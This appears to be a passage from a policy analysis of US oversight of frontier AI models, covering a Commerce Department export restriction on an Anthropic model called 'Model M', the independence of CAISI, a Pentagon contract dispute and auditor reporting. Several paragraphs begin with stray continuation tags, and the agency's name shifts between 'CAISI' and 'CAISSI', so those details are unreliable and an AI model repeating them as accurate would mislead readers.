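The export restriction is the most useful case for anyone designing an inspection. Commerce contained both the testers and the officials who could restrict a model, but this did not ensure that evidence passed between them. Commerce also gave Anthropic too little detail to fix the problem quickly. Under the procedure suggested for Model M's last ten days, Commerce would have had to state its evidence and the smallest remedy it would accept. Anthropic could then have started immediately on the new classifier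 that became a large part of the eventual solution.

The danger on 12 June may have been too urgent for an exchange of documents, as Commerce's defenders could argue. That would justify a short emergency hold with reasons to follow, but not a restriction without an end date. The government could also restrict only foreign access to the model and, unlike the European Commission, had no dedicated power to require better safeguards.

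A law could fairly simply fix CAISI's changes of director and unclear reporting line by giving the director a fixed term and requiring a published chain of command. Britain's experience suggests that such a law isn't strictly necessary, since UK AISI publishes often from inside a ministry. But UK AISI's freedom depends on ministers still allowing it, and American officials took away CAISI's freedom within a few weeks.

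The remedy for the Pentagon dispute would be to separate buying models from testing them. An agency that is fighting a developer over a contract should not control the government's only access to that developer's models. CAISI's position within the Commerce Department provided some of that separation, at least until Commerce issued its own restriction.

The task force can still repair the auditors' arrangement before it fails. It could set a date for each auditor's report and name the agency that will receive it. If it names CAISSI, it should first make sure CAISSI may attend the meetings where other agencies would hear the results.
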